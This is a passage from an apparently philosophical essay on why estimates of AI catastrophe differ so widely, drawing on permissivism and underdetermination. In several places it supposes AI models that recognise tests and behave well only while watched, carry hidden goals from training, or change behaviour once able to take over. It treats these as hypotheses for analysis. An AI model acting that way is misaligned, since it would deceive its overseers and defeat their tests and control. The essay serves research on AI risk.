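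In Schoenfield's version of permissivism, reasonable people can differ because they have different epistemic standards, or ways of forming credences from evidence that they trust to lead them to the truth. Two podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues argued that a probability is valid only if similar events have happened before and the mechanism is known. By that standard, nobody should put a number on AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks a sound causal argument is enough without precedents could estimate 30% from the same facts.

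Critics object that permissivism makes credences arbitrary. Someone who gives 50% might have given 1% had they studied at a different university or joined a different online forum. Schoenfield answers that people whose standards are reasonable needn't give up a belief just because they learn that such an accident led them to it. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, thinks this answer fails, though his own defence of permissivism also relies on standards.

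Permissivism is easiest to accept for small differences, as in Kelly's example, where one person assigns a probability of 70% and another slightly less. It is harder to accept that the same evidence permits both 1% and 50%, because the odds differ by a factor of 99. But the permitted range may well be wide for alignment, because so much depends on which past cases people count and how far they trust a theoretical argument.

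Different starting points matter less when people share evidence and agree on what it means. If the people at 1% and 50% both saw results that were 1,000 times as likely if alignment fails as if it succeeds, their probabilities would rise to 91% and 99.9%. Their odds would still be 99 times apart, but they would agree on almost every decision. Permissivism can therefore explain why people begin far apart, but not why they remain far apart once they have plenty of good data.

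### Evidence that fits more than one theory

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits rival hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

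The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so when an experiment contradicts a prediction, the fault could lie in the hypothesis or in any of the assumptions. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found that planet, Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep almost any belief if they change enough others.

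Alignment researchers face the same choice when a model that pessimists expected to misbehave behaves well. They can give up the expectation or suppose that the model recognised the test. That explanation could be right, as the prediction of Neptune was, or wrong, as the prediction of Vulcan was. Researchers can look for test recognition separately, as astronomers looked for the planets, and they should trust the explanation less each time a careful search finds none.

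Duhem also worried that the right theory might be one nobody had thought of. Physicists once argued over whether light was a stream of particles or a wave in some medium, and he asked why it could not be something else. Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that this has happened throughout the history of science. The evidence for Aristotle's physics, and then for Newton's, also supported later theories that no one had yet conceived. The philosopher Philip Kitcher replies that scientists needn't suspend belief until somebody produces an actual rival. That is reasonable for a mature science, but less so for alignment, which is young and concerns systems nobody has built. Training might give advanced AI something that neither side has described, rather than human values or the "alien drives" that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

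Underdetermination may last only until better evidence arrives, or it may be that no possible evidence could resolve it. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that new instruments often let scientists decide between theories that had seemed permanently tied.

### The argument that the tie will last

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that new evidence is unlikely to settle disagreement over the chance of an AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would reach about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth is canonical, because observations of orbits lead everyone towards the same answer. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power.

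Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which superintelligence is an incoming asteroid. The essay uses these two pictures as its example and treats each as a programming language. An ideal reasoner gives a hypothesis a higher starting credence if it takes less code to write down, and each extra bit halves the credence. A story about a deceptive AI may be short in Yudkowsky's language and long in Bostrom's, while the reverse may be true of a story in which institutions adapt.

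Suppose, with invented figures, that the first reasoner's language shortens the description of the dangerous story by ten bits, and the second's shortens the safe one by the same amount. Each saving multiplies the odds of that story by 1,024. If the dangerous story implies a 90% risk of catastrophe and the safe one a 1% risk, the first reasoner's overall estimate is about 90% and the second's about 1%.

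The record of AI so far does little to bring the two reasoners together, as evidence normally would, because it fits both of their stories and the likelihood ratio between them stays near 1. News that seems relevant may not bring them closer either. If a new model finds many unknown security holes in software, one reasoner may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it and raise their estimate of the risk, while the other expects the scare to push governments into acting and lowers theirs.

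The essay models the gap between such reasoners as a random walk. Suppose each new observation either halves or doubles the ratio between the odds of the people at 1% and 50%. If every observation narrows the gap, they agree after about seven. If 40% of observations widen it, they need about 35 on average, and if 49% do, about 350. If 60% widen it, they have only about a 6% chance of ever agreeing.

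A reader objected that everyday facts about algorithms, politics and economics already contain enough information for an ideal reasoner to settle the matter. People who argue about AI appeal to general models of how the world works, and others test those models against further facts. The reader imagined a planet that no large meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching and could work out from physics alone what would happen.

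The writer agreed about the meteor because its mechanism is known, but replied that people dispute the mechanism for AI. Even a large amount of data can't help decide between two hypotheses if both predict it equally well.

Evidence cannot decide between two hypotheses that predict exactly the same record, but the essay doesn't show that the main views on alignment are like this. Views about how training shapes goals have consequences for existing models, and some people, such as Dalrymple, have changed their minds considerably after looking at those models. The essay's example of Bostrom and Yudkowsky is also a poor fit, as its writer partly concedes in a footnote. Bostrom considers risks from 1% to 99% instead of defending one figure, so the two disagree mainly about which risks are worth taking.

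The claim that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting credences untouched is too strong. Suppose one view gives superhuman AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another gives it 0.01%. The first implies a 13% chance of a safe century and the second a 99% chance, so a safe century would multiply the odds of the second view relative to the first by more than 7. Safe years would fail to count against a view only if its predicted catastrophe could always be moved to a later date.

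### Defining permanent loss

The essay also argues that nobody can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" by watching for a limited time, since humanity might begin to recover the year after the watching stops. A program that simulates possible futures and counts the disasters must stop each simulation somewhere, so it will misclassify some futures. A more detailed definition of the loss reduces the errors, but neither data nor computation can supply all the details. People have to choose the rest, and they may choose differently.

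This makes "permanent" impossible to pin down completely, but it can hardly explain a gap between 1% and 50%. By the essay's mathematics, the smallest unavoidable error halves with each extra bit of detail, so it could be tiny. The problem also doesn't arise for extinction by a set date, which the 2022 tournament asked about, because a simulation can count the survivors.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the clear part of the question from the unclear part. It multiplies the chance of a precisely defined catastrophe by the chance that existential loss accompanies or follows it, then adds the chance of existential loss without that catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control. With invented figures of 10%, 40% and 1%, the total is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.01, or 5%. Two people whose totals are 5% and 2% might find that they agree on the 10% chance of catastrophe and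 differ only about the chance of recovery.

### Which disagreements could end

The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. They would also have to agree on which way the event should move their estimates. This second condition matters because people can read the same event differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, some concerned participants said they would be reassured if evaluators found dangerous abilities in time. Rival camps can reach this kind of agreement on some parts of the alignment question but not on others.

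| Part of the question | Main reason people disagree | What could end the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a repair to an existing model worked | Too few good tests, and some bad reasoning | Harder and more realistic tests |
| Whether training on long tasks produces hidden goals | Nobody has gathered the evidence | Experiments on contained models |
| How alignment changes with capability | Few comparable measurements across models | Repeating the same tests on each generation |
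| Whether a system changes its behaviour once it could take over | Present evidence fits both answers | Possibly nothing until such a system exists |
| Which past cases to count, and how far to trust long arguments | Different but reasonable standards | Perhaps nothing, though data could make it matter less |
| What counts as permanent loss | Different definitions | Agreeing on a definition |

Most of the underdetermination in the table is temporary. The underdetermination about takeover is also temporary in the philosophers' sense, because a system that could take over would eventually provide the evidence. But developers need the answer before they build such a system, so for their purposes it may as well be permanent. Until the evidence arrives, people's credences about takeover stay close to where they started. How far apart those credences can reasonably be depends on whether White or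 Schoenfield is right. Those who accept the uniqueness thesis must say that nearly everyone has the wrong credence, and they have no agreed way to find out who has the right one.

Laudan and Leplin's point about instruments gives some reason for hope even here, because two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour can predict different things inside the model. An interpretability tool that could read a model's goals would tell them apart. Researchers could check such a tool only on models too weak to take over. If the tool then found nothing wrong in a much stronger model, they would have to decide whether the model was safe or the tool had stopped working.
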